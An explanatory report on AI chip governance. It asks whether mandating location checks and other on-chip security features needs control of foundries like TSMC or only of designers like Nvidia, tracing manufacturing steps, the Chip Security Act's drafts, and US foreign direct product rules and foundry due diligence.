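# Whether mandating on-chip governance features requires control of the fab or only of the chip designer

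## How an AI chip is made, and what "control" could mean

On-chip governance uses functions in a computer chip or its firmware, called governance features, to report or limit where or how people use the chip. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its internal controllers. One governance feature might report a chip's rough location. Another, a usage limit, might stop or slow the chip unless its owner meets set conditions. The idea mostly concerns the specialized processors in AI data centers, above all the GPUs (graphics processing units) that the American company Nvidia sells. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China and several other countries, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act would require location checks to counter this smuggling.

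*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a detailed plan built around a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, that license was current. CNAS judged that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary parts. It estimated that the hardest remaining work, on resistance to tampering, would take between 18 months and four years.

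All of that is work for a chip designer, and Nvidia is a fabless designer, meaning it designs and sells chips but pays others to make them. Nvidia's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging as jobs for its suppliers. The most important supplier is TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs in factories called fabs. So a government that orders Nvidia to add a feature is ordering a company that will not make the chips itself. Whether this matters depends on what happens to a chip between design and sale.

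### From circuit description to sale

A data-center GPU starts as a specification of what the chip must do and its required speed, size and power use. Engineers turn the specification into a description of the circuit's behavior, written in something much like a programming language. Design software converts that description into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a file that fixes the place and shape of every transistor and wire. Designers rarely do all of this alone, and *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) describes how they license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies and build them into the layout. A governance feature that needs its own circuits has to be included at this stage, because a later software update cannot add circuits missing from the layout.

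Tape-out is the handover of the finished design files. The foundry, or a third party, turns them into masks, patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon one layer at a time. TSMC builds the transistors by depositing and etching material and implanting ions, then adds metal wiring on top, in 20 or more layers for a complex chip. The product is a wafer, a thin disc carrying many copies of the circuit. Technicians test the wafer to find the working copies and cut it into separate dies.

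A bare die still needs power, cooling and connections to the outside. An AI chip also needs memory very close by, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A packaging process called CoWoS joins the die and the memory on a common base. In the standard arrangement, a separate packaging and test house (OSAT) does the packaging, but CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, so a foundry can do this job too. According to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), Nvidia uses both arrangements, with TSMC supplying wafers and CoWoS and two OSATs, Amkor and SPIL, adding advanced packaging capacity. Technicians then test the finished parts and sort them by performance.

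Key loading happens somewhere in this run of tests. This step gives a chip its device key (a secret unique to that chip) and a certificate in which Nvidia vouches for the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the security design of Nvidia's H100 GPU from the outside, places the step "during silicon manufacturing", which could mean wafer test or final test.

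Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron then assemble the final products, which Nvidia sells to cloud companies and AI developers, often through server makers. Some of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, the software that lets a computer use the GPU, so Nvidia can update that firmware long after the sale without involving a factory.

A single chip may cross several borders during production. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported in July that TSMC had made some of the first GB300 GPUs in Arizona but was still flying them to Taiwan for packaging. Every Arizona-made die in Nvidia's Blackwell family was making the same trip at the time, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026).

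### Keys, fuses and signatures

Most governance features rely on security parts that Nvidia's chips already contain. The simplest is the one-time fuse, a tiny on-chip link that can't be restored once blown, which makes it suitable for storing information that must never change. Nvidia also uses fuses for repairs. According to an Nvidia support advisory, diagnostics on Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100, can blow fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel. The H100's fuses also hold the device key, and according to Gu and colleagues, only one small processor on the chip can read it.

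A device key is a private key with a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip, provided nobody has copied the private key. This proof is useful to buyers because some vendors sell fake parts. Levine recounts how the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked online vendors for military-grade parts using part numbers that did not exist. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and a handful of them delivered.

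The root of trust is a small isolated block that holds the secret keys and checks firmware before it runs. On the H100, boot code fixed in the silicon checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. At each stage, the chip runs the firmware only if it has a valid signature, which only Nvidia can produce because it keeps the private key. Nvidia says it introduced GPU firmware authentication with the Volta V100 and put the root of trust on the die starting with Hopper.

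Attestation, which combines these parts, is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. On the H100, a checking program first collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root so that a doctored driver cannot supply a fake. It checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Then it fetches the report, which contains 64 records with digital fingerprints of firmware and settings, and compares these with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch shows only that the chip differs from the reference, which can happen without tampering. With older drivers, some Hopper GPUs failed the check because Nvidia's own diagnostics had switched off bad memory channels.

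Every certificate in that chain leads back to Nvidia, which is why a designer can do so much alone. The fingerprints cover firmware and settings, but they don't show whether the circuits match the layout Nvidia sent to TSMC. A chip with altered circuits and a genuine key could therefore pass verification.

### Three questions inside one

Whether a mandate requires control of the fab depends on three separate questions: whom a government can legally order to add a feature, who is able to build it, and what evidence would show that they built it correctly and that nobody has altered it since.

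The US government has strong legal leverage over Nvidia, which has its headquarters in California and needs US licenses to export many of its best chips. A mandate covering the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips would also need cooperation from other governments, though CNAS argued that this supply chain lies within a small number of allied countries and that only they would have to coordinate.

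Whether a chip designer can add a feature alone depends on the feature. Nvidia can write software by itself, and by December 2025 it had built a location check that customers install on their own machines, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A new circuit needs the foundry, as every circuit does, but TSMC manufactures it from the design file and doesn't need to know what it is for. If the feature relies on a device key, someone also has to load that key properly.

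Levine reviewed the methods for detecting tampering and concluded that none can show for certain whether someone has altered a chip. An analyst can use electron microscopes to recover the layout of a finished chip and compare it with the original, but the work is slow and expensive and destroys some or all of the chip. Small natural differences between chips complicate gentler tests, such as those of timing or power use. The designer's own work is also hard for outsiders to check. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the H100's security design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages because Nvidia publishes so little of it.

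So it is consistent to hold both that an order to Nvidia would get a feature built and that nobody could vouch for the result without some knowledge of what happens in the factory.

### Where a feature can fail

How much a view into the factory is worth depends on where the feature goes wrong. There are four places to look.

The design itself may be flawed. A designer that expects a feature to reduce sales has little reason to build it well, and honest designers make mistakes. Gu and colleagues found one in the H100's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Nvidia had encrypted the commands on one channel but left most of the accompanying metadata readable, so an attacker in control of the host machine could track the commands and perhaps reorder or repeat them. A dishonest supplier of circuit blocks or design software could deliberately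 introduce more serious flaws. Authority over a fab would not prevent any of these flaws, because the fab reproduces whatever is in the design.

Someone at the foundry could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden and deliberate change to the chip's circuits, or alter the materials so that a part wears out early. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, observe that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the security circuit they are targeting and for defenders to find a Trojan. This tampering is the failure that authority over a fab addresses directly.

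Keys may leak at the test site, and a thief with a copy of a chip's private key can sign false reports in that chip's name. Overproduction, in which a foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered, becomes much more useful to a cheat if someone at the test site loads valid keys into the surplus chips. The power to certify devices can be held close to the factory floor. NVIDIA (2026), in documentation for its network switch trays rather than its GPUs, assigns this power to a "provisioning facility" authority, with multiple instances for each manufacturing facility. Authority over a fab would help with counting wafers, but it would protect the keys only if it extended to the test floor, which may belong to another company in another country.

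Finally, the owner may tamper with the chip after buying it. Chip security has traditionally protected users against outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues stress that with a governance feature, the user may be the attacker. They call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to beat it, and tamper-resistant if only some of them do. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent tampering, but it leaves traces that an inspector can spot quickly and cheaply. Nvidia did not design the H100's confidential computing to withstand someone who opens the package and probes the inside, although Gu and colleagues think such an attack would be difficult and would probably ruin the chip. Control of the fab doesn't help at this stage, because the fab has already finished its work.

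### Owning, governing, inspecting, buying

Authority over a fab also comes in degrees, and ownership gives the most. An owner hires the staff, sets the procedures and can post its own people beside the machines. Some chip companies own their fabs, but Nvidia prefers to avoid what it calls the "significant costs and risks" of running manufacturing operations. Ownership would not settle the question of evidence, because employees can deceive an owner and a company with its own fab still buys circuit blocks and design tools from other companies.

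Legal jurisdiction is a government's power to make rules for a plant and punish breaches of them, whoever owns it. TSMC's Arizona fab is Taiwanese-owned but operates under American law. But as long as its dies are flown to Taiwan for packaging, American territorial jurisdiction covers the printing of the circuit and not the later steps, which may include key loading.

A right to inspect is narrower, and a government can have it without owning anything. In February 2026 the US government licensed the export of small amounts of H200 GPUs to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. Nvidia had earned nothing under the license when it filed its annual report that month. The government needed no stake in a fab to impose this condition, but the inspection covers finished chips, not the plant that made them, so it can find only what tests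 on a finished chip can find. A right to enter the fab, watch the process and take samples would be much stronger.

The remaining form of control is contract, which is the form Nvidia has. Nvidia is a very large customer and pays in advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reported a $1.5 billion prepayment to Amkor for packaging and testing in Arizona. By October Nvidia was spending billions to reserve substrates, packaging and chip testing through 2028, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Nvidia's suppliers also make contracts with each other. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported that the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June on packaging and testing in the United States.

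These deals buy capacity, but a customer with that much money in a supplier's plant is also well placed to ask for security terms, such as audits, wafer counts or its own key-loading equipment on the test floor. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a supplier that breaks one risks damages and lost business, whereas breaking a law might lead to prison. Still, a law that names only Nvidia could indirectly bind TSMC and Amkor if it required Nvidia to write such terms into its orders.

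## Whom the Chip Security Act would bind

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on location checks for AI chips, would have the Secretary of Commerce set a condition that listed chips must meet before anyone could lawfully ship them abroad. It does not name Nvidia or any other company. Even people who follow the bill closely describe its target differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that Commerce would make demands of "chipmakers". FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a call for support from an advocacy group, referred to "advanced chip manufacturers", which taken literally would mean TSMC. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, said the duty would fall on exporters. CBO's reading is the closest to the text, but the text has changed a good deal since 2025.

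### From "outfitted with" to "secured by"

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 with seven cosponsors. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that listed chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they went abroad. This very likely means a function in the chip or its firmware. Commerce also had a year to study stronger "secondary" mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how a smuggled chip works.

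Two months later the drafters marked up a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). They struck out "outfitted with" and wrote "be secured by", and they deleted the studies of workload checks and of altering smuggled chips. They also added examples of what counts as a chip security mechanism. The latest available version is an amendment to the annual defense bill that Huizenga drew up in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It keeps the examples with small changes:

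- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has approval to keep the chips
- periodic statements from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organization that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that every chip is accounted for
- "ping-based" location checks, in which a chip exchanges messages with a trusted server at a known place
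- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Under the amendment, the company must certify continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The amendment calls this statement an "attestation", but it differs from the attestation an H100 produces because the company is vouching for its own conduct.

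Auditing serial numbers can help secure a chip, but an audit is not something a chip can be outfitted with. Of the three named examples, only the ping plainly needs the designer's help. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Ireland could count its GPUs and sign a statement without involving Nvidia. So in its weakest form the mandate would require control of neither the fab nor the chip designer. Commerce would choose the mechanisms, and could set different ones for different regions and parties.

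| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
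| Who must supply information for Commerce's records | Holders of export licenses | Holders of export licenses | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, export and several other activities |
| Companies that only fabricate chips | No exemption | Exempt from every requirement | Exempt from the mechanism requirements |

The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 came between the last two versions. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main passages. By then the bill's purpose had already moved from location to diversion, and "shall" had become "may" for the stronger mechanisms. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and that nuclear inspections include surprise visits for this reason. The objection is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem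 itself because periodic audits can be unannounced.

Huizenga's June amendment loosened the committee's text in two further places. It changed verification "to the maximum extent practicable" to verification "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce itself must send to Congress within 210 days. A Secretary who disliked the mandate could therefore narrow it by recommending little. The committee's text also required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location a mechanism could not confirm, but under the June amendment the rule "may" include such a requirement.

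### A duty that begins at the border

All these versions attach the duty to export, reexport and in-country transfer. The terms come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of commercial goods with military uses. Export means sending an item out of the United States, reexport means sending it from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer means a change of user or use within one foreign country. Making a chip is none of these, so TSMC could make a wafer of GPUs with no security mechanism, and no duty would arise until someone exported, reexported or transferred the products.

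A company in Malaysia that sold its old GPUs to another company there would make an in-country transfer, so chips that left the factory years before the law might need a mechanism at resale. An audit or a firmware update could serve, but because the chips are already made, a new circuit could not be added. A GPU that goes straight into a data center in Texas would not need a mechanism. For a chip made and packaged in Taiwan, the duty matters only if US export rules cover the chip. That depends largely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

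The June amendment identifies the chips by their export classifications, the codes Commerce already uses to control advanced processors and the computers that contain them. It excludes central processing units and chips that mainly route network traffic. It would also exclude gaming cards if their designer neither designed nor marketed them for data centers, even if a buyer used them in one. The destinations of concern are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

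The amendment never states who must act when a chip does not meet the requirement. Commerce would have to seek public comments on guidance "to clarify the categories of persons subject to this requirement", so the drafters knew they had left this open. Nvidia is an obvious candidate, but it often sells through server makers. A server maker that ships a finished machine abroad is also an exporter, though it cannot change the GPU's firmware. If Commerce chose pings, the server maker would have to depend on Nvidia for them, as Nvidia depends on TSMC for silicon.

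Violations would count as violations of the Export Control Reform Act, which can carry prison terms. CBO estimated that the bill would impose a mandate on the private sector, with costs below the threshold in federal law. It made that estimate in May, based on the committee's text, when Commerce had not chosen a mechanism. A yearly inventory would presumably cost less than a redesigned chip.

### Six limits on the mandate

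The June amendment contains six rules of construction, which limit how the rest of it can be interpreted. Each completes the phrase "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to".

*Kill switches and geofencing.* Commerce does not have to require any mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do. The bill's two examples are kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it from working outside an approved area. This keeps usage limits, including the operating licenses that CNAS proposed, out of the mandate. The same rule covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2025 text lacked the word "meaningfully". Its addition helps supporters of pings, because almost any channel for remote checks gives attackers a new target.

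Commerce also does not have to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". The 2025 drafts ruled out a "hardware-based" location check. An opponent could have applied that term to a ping signed with an H100's device key, because the key is stored in the chip's fuses. But the ping requires no physical change, since the fuses are already there. The newer wording therefore suits a designer that can build its location check from parts it has already shipped.

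*Foundries.* The mechanism requirements do not apply to a person that fabricates covered products "unless the person also designs the respective covered integrated circuit products". This exemption clearly benefits TSMC. The word "respective" means that a company such as Intel, which both designs chips and runs fabs, would have to meet the requirements for its own data-center GPUs but not for chips it made to a customer's design. The Act defines neither "designs" nor "fabricates". Leaving "designs" undefined could cause trouble for custom chips that two companies develop together, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether Amkor's packaging and testing counts as fabrication.

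TSMC flies dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, which shows why a foundry would want the exemption. If Commerce treated a bare die as a covered product, the die would need a security mechanism before it left the United States, when it cannot yet run firmware. With the exemption, TSMC would not have to provide one. But the condition applies to the product, so Commerce might still expect Nvidia to arrange an inventory or a company statement for the shipment.

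*Other uses.* Commerce does not have to require mechanisms for exports of chips and computers that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centers.

The amendment does not limit the government's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act or any other law. A foundry that the mandate does not cover is therefore still subject to any other export rules that apply to it.

*Chips at home.* Commerce does not have to apply the requirements to products in the United States.

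How firm these limits are depends on the verb "direct". Read literally, the rules only list what Congress is not ordering Commerce to do. Commerce could still do those things under any other power it holds, and elsewhere the amendment gives it wide discretion over mechanisms. TSMC would certainly argue, if Commerce tried to bind it, that Congress would hardly have listed six things so carefully if it meant to leave Commerce free to do them all. The literal reading fits the words better, but the drafters could have settled the question by writing "the Secretary may not" or by expressly preserving Commerce's discretion to do these things.

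This argument matters little for the basic mandate, which requires mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. A circuit that still has to be designed and taped out would not qualify. The earliest text, from May 2025, contained the same phrase, so its first stage did not require new silicon either, even though it referred to outfitting chips.

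### What a foundry would have to tell Commerce

Commerce could keep a record of covered chips abroad, with the location and current user of each. In the 2025 versions, it could demand information for this record only from holders of export licenses. The drafters had not fully worked out the idea. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August 2025 discussion draft for the previous defense bill, includes the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

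By June 2026 the bill had extended the power to request information to anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard, oversee, distribute or export a covered chip going abroad, or to transfer it under a license. The foundry exemption had also narrowed. Both 2025 drafts exempted foundries from "any requirements", which would have included requests for information, but the June wording exempts them only from "any chip security mechanism requirements". Together, these changes mean TSMC would not have to secure the chips but might have to answer questions about them. The same is true of Amkor, whether or not its work counts as fabrication.

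Commerce may use this power to request only what it needs to keep the record, and the bill's examples are "essential information" about the security mechanisms and about who is using a chip abroad. A list matching serial numbers to the certificates loaded at final test would probably qualify, since without it Commerce could not tell which chip had answered a ping. A count of all finished chips would help expose overproduction but is harder to justify, because the power covers only products that are "being exported" or otherwise transferred, and nobody has declared the surplus chips for export. The power does not let inspectors enter a fab, watch the test floor or take samples. Commerce would therefore depend on what the foundry chose to report, though the foundry would face a legal penalty for lying.

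Keeping the record is also optional. Rehman argues it should be compulsory, because the same data could later help verify an international treaty on AI.

### New silicon from an exempt foundry

The stronger mechanisms, which the drafters now call "enhanced", come later and could go further. Commerce must assess possible improvements within two years of enactment, then repeat the assessment annually for three more years. It must cover ways to stop people from tampering with chips or disabling their mechanisms, the effect on performance, the risk of adding vulnerabilities, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat each method at scale. Within two years of completing the assessment, Commerce may require chips "to incorporate" the improvements it has identified. That wording is much closer than "secured by" to the original "outfitted with".

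Suppose Commerce decides in 2029 that every data-center GPU must carry a sensor on the die that permanently records any attempt to open the package. The definition of a chip security mechanism includes "hardware-enabled" ones, and Commerce must study resistance to tampering. The sensor would not stop the chip, so it is not a kill switch. It would require a physical change, but the rule about physical changes mentions only location verification mechanisms. Nvidia could reply that a sensor whose job is to protect a location check is part of that check. This is Nvidia's best argument, and it might win. If it failed, Commerce could require the sensor. The rule about physical changes would apply much more clearly to a new circuit that itself verified location, and a circuit that shut down a smuggled chip would conflict with the rule on kill switches.

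The sensor could still be built under the foundry exemption, because the duty would fall on Nvidia as the designer and TSMC would manufacture the circuit from Nvidia's files like any other. But Commerce could not directly require TSMC to show that it built the sensor correctly. It would have to work through Nvidia and its contracts, perhaps by accepting the mechanism only if Nvidia could provide test results from the factory.

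Time is a firmer obstacle. If the bill became law in December 2026 on the June schedule, Commerce would have to propose rules after 270 days and finish them, with the basic requirement in force, by December 2027. The first assessment of enhancements would be due a year later, and a requirement based on it could arrive as late as December 2030, which is the four-year wait that Rehman complains about. The last of the repeated assessments would be due in 2031, so a requirement based on it could arrive as late as about 2033. Commerce could move sooner. CNAS estimates that tamper resistance could take up to four years, so a designer that waited for a final rule before starting might well have no compliant chips to sell in time.

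Commerce could also waive any of these requirements if it first found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the mandate. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gave the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill, because Congress passes it every year.

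The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but that vote alone does not establish that the House adopted Huizenga's draft amendment from June. *Tech* (2026), a July article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the managers of the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act, which Banks is a leading supporter of, along with two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. In late August Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three.

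On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for adding the chip measures to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, said it was the first time he had done so. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's was the last approval supporters needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills. Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report on December 4, expected negotiators to release the full package within days. It was not yet clear whether the package would keep the foundry exemption or, if so, which version.

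## How US export rules already reach foundries and packaging firms

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan already work under American export law, whether or not Congress keeps the foundry exemption in the Chip Security Act. For some customers, TSMC has to fill in vetting forms, confirm transistor counts and send quarterly sales reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The US government doesn't own these fabs and has no police powers in Taiwan, but it can impose these requirements because the fabs depend on American software and machines.

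### From an American machine to a Taiwanese chip

The legal basis is BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, which can bring a foreign-made item under US export controls in two ways. The item may be the "direct product" of specified technology or software that the US controls. Or it may come from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that has a major component that is one.

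The second way matters most for a fab. Suppose an American company uses controlled technology to build an etching machine and sells it to TSMC. If the machine counts as a major component of the fab, the chips that TSMC makes with it can fall under US rules, even if they contain no American parts. For an AI chip, the full test runs roughly as follows:

1. *Tools.* Does the design software or any major equipment in the fab trace back to the specified US technology? For advanced chips the answer is almost always yes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that making them requires American technology, software and tools.
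2. *Product.* Is the chip of a type that the rule covers? The most powerful AI chips have the export classification 3A090.a, which depends on performance.
3. *Destination or customer.* The rule has several versions. The one for advanced computing covers shipments to any country, a scope that BIS kept in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Another version depends on the customer. BIS first wrote it for Huawei and in 2022 extended it to other Chinese organizations, as Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts. Those organizations carry a special footnote on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.
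4. *License.* Does this particular shipment need one? A chip can come under US rules and still travel freely, depending on where it is going, who will use it and for what.

### What a foundry risks by refusing

BIS can fine a company, including a foreign one, up to twice the value of an unauthorized transaction. The German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of hard drives. Both penalties were far below the maximum, and a company of TSMC's size could absorb fines on that scale.

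Losing access to American suppliers would be much worse. A foundry on the Entity List would need licenses for new machines, spare parts and software updates, and a leading-edge fab could not go long without them. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatened foreign companies involved in evasion with Entity List designations and temporary export bans, and countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements. The threat is probably more believable against a small packaging firm than against TSMC, because Nvidia would be among the first companies hurt if TSMC's fabs stopped.

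Taiwanese law has given Washington little help because, as of June 2026, it did not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). That may change, as Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align local rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026). A matching Taiwanese law would add enforcement power that US law lacks, since Taiwanese officials can enter a plant in Taiwan without another government's permission.

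### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processors

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910, an AI processor, until US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei then gave chip designs to Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*. TSMC made the dies on a 7-nanometer-class process, apparently without realizing they were for Huawei.

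The arrangement became public in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights examined an Ascend 910B and found TSMC-made silicon inside. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments, as Evertiq reported, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* notes that Sophgo denied any links to Huawei. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

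By then Huawei had a large stock. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank whom Mezha cites, estimated that TSMC had made about three million dies of the matching design. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* gives a figure of about a million Ascend 910C processors, roughly a year's supply for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so three million would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors. The estimates are compatible if some dies went into the older 910B or failed during packaging. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C a year after TSMC stopped deliveries.

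The penalty is less certain. Reuters reported on April 8, 2025, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation, and Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. If the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales, a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 per die. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, Commerce typically starts by sending a proposed charging letter, and the company has 30 days to respond. Commerce had taken no official action at the time, and no settlement appears to have followed.

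The die closely resembled a chip that TSMC had once made for Huawei, so TSMC might well have caught the order by comparing the two layouts. But as BIS acknowledges, a foundry's contracts may forbid it from analyzing a customer's confidential design files, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.

### Guilty until counted

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule on due diligence by foundries and packaging firms. Its earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging firm to build it into a product that exceeded the limits. The new rule therefore relies on two facts that manufacturers can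 check: the process generation, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count of the finished package, which the foundry can get from the packaging firm.

The rule covers logic chips made on a process of the 16/14-nanometer generation or a newer one. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to ship such a chip, the rule presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a, whatever the customer says about its performance. The company can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

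- *An approved designer ordered the chip.* BIS and other agencies vetted the companies on this list, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet.
- *An authorized designer ordered it.* This status is for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies. They can't be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or have a parent company based in one. They must also agree to give the foundry information for BIS.
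- *The finished package is small enough.* The foundry, or one of 24 approved packaging firms, must confirm that the whole package has fewer transistors than a set limit, originally 30 billion. The approved firms include Amkor, Samsung and TSMC itself.

When the designer is approved, overcoming the presumption lets the foundry rely on the designer's own classification of the chip. Powerful chips are still subject to export controls. Nvidia's data-center GPUs, for example, remain controlled because Nvidia classifies them as controlled.

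Every quarter, foundries must report to BIS on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. The report identifies the designer and gives the product names, any known model numbers and the quantities sold. A vetting form accompanies the report, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anybody seems to be overpaying. If the answer to any question is yes and the foundry can't explain it, the foundry must investigate before going ahead. BIS chose to collect the reports from foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many design or package them.

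Under this rule, the 7-nanometer process would have triggered the presumption, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorized designer. The only remaining way to overcome the presumption would have been the transistor count. If Sophgo had wanted bare dies to package elsewhere, neither TSMC nor an approved firm could have vouched for the finished product, so TSMC would have needed a license and would not have had to determine whether Sophgo was lying.

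### Eighteen months of doubt

The Trump administration weakened the due-diligence rule in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had published a day before the due-diligence rule. The due-diligence rule made foundries presume that a chip was controlled, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a license to ship controlled chips almost anywhere. Without the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could presume that a chip was controlled and still ship it to some countries without a license. A front company for Huawei could exploit this gap by setting up in one of those countries.

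John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, raised this gap in a letter that Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* covered in August 2026. He wrote that the announcement left unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to non-approved designers outside China without the required checks. The article says the administration had declined to enforce the due-diligence rule itself, but that seems to be a mix-up. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) postponed one of the rule's deadlines, which would have been odd if BIS had abandoned the rule.

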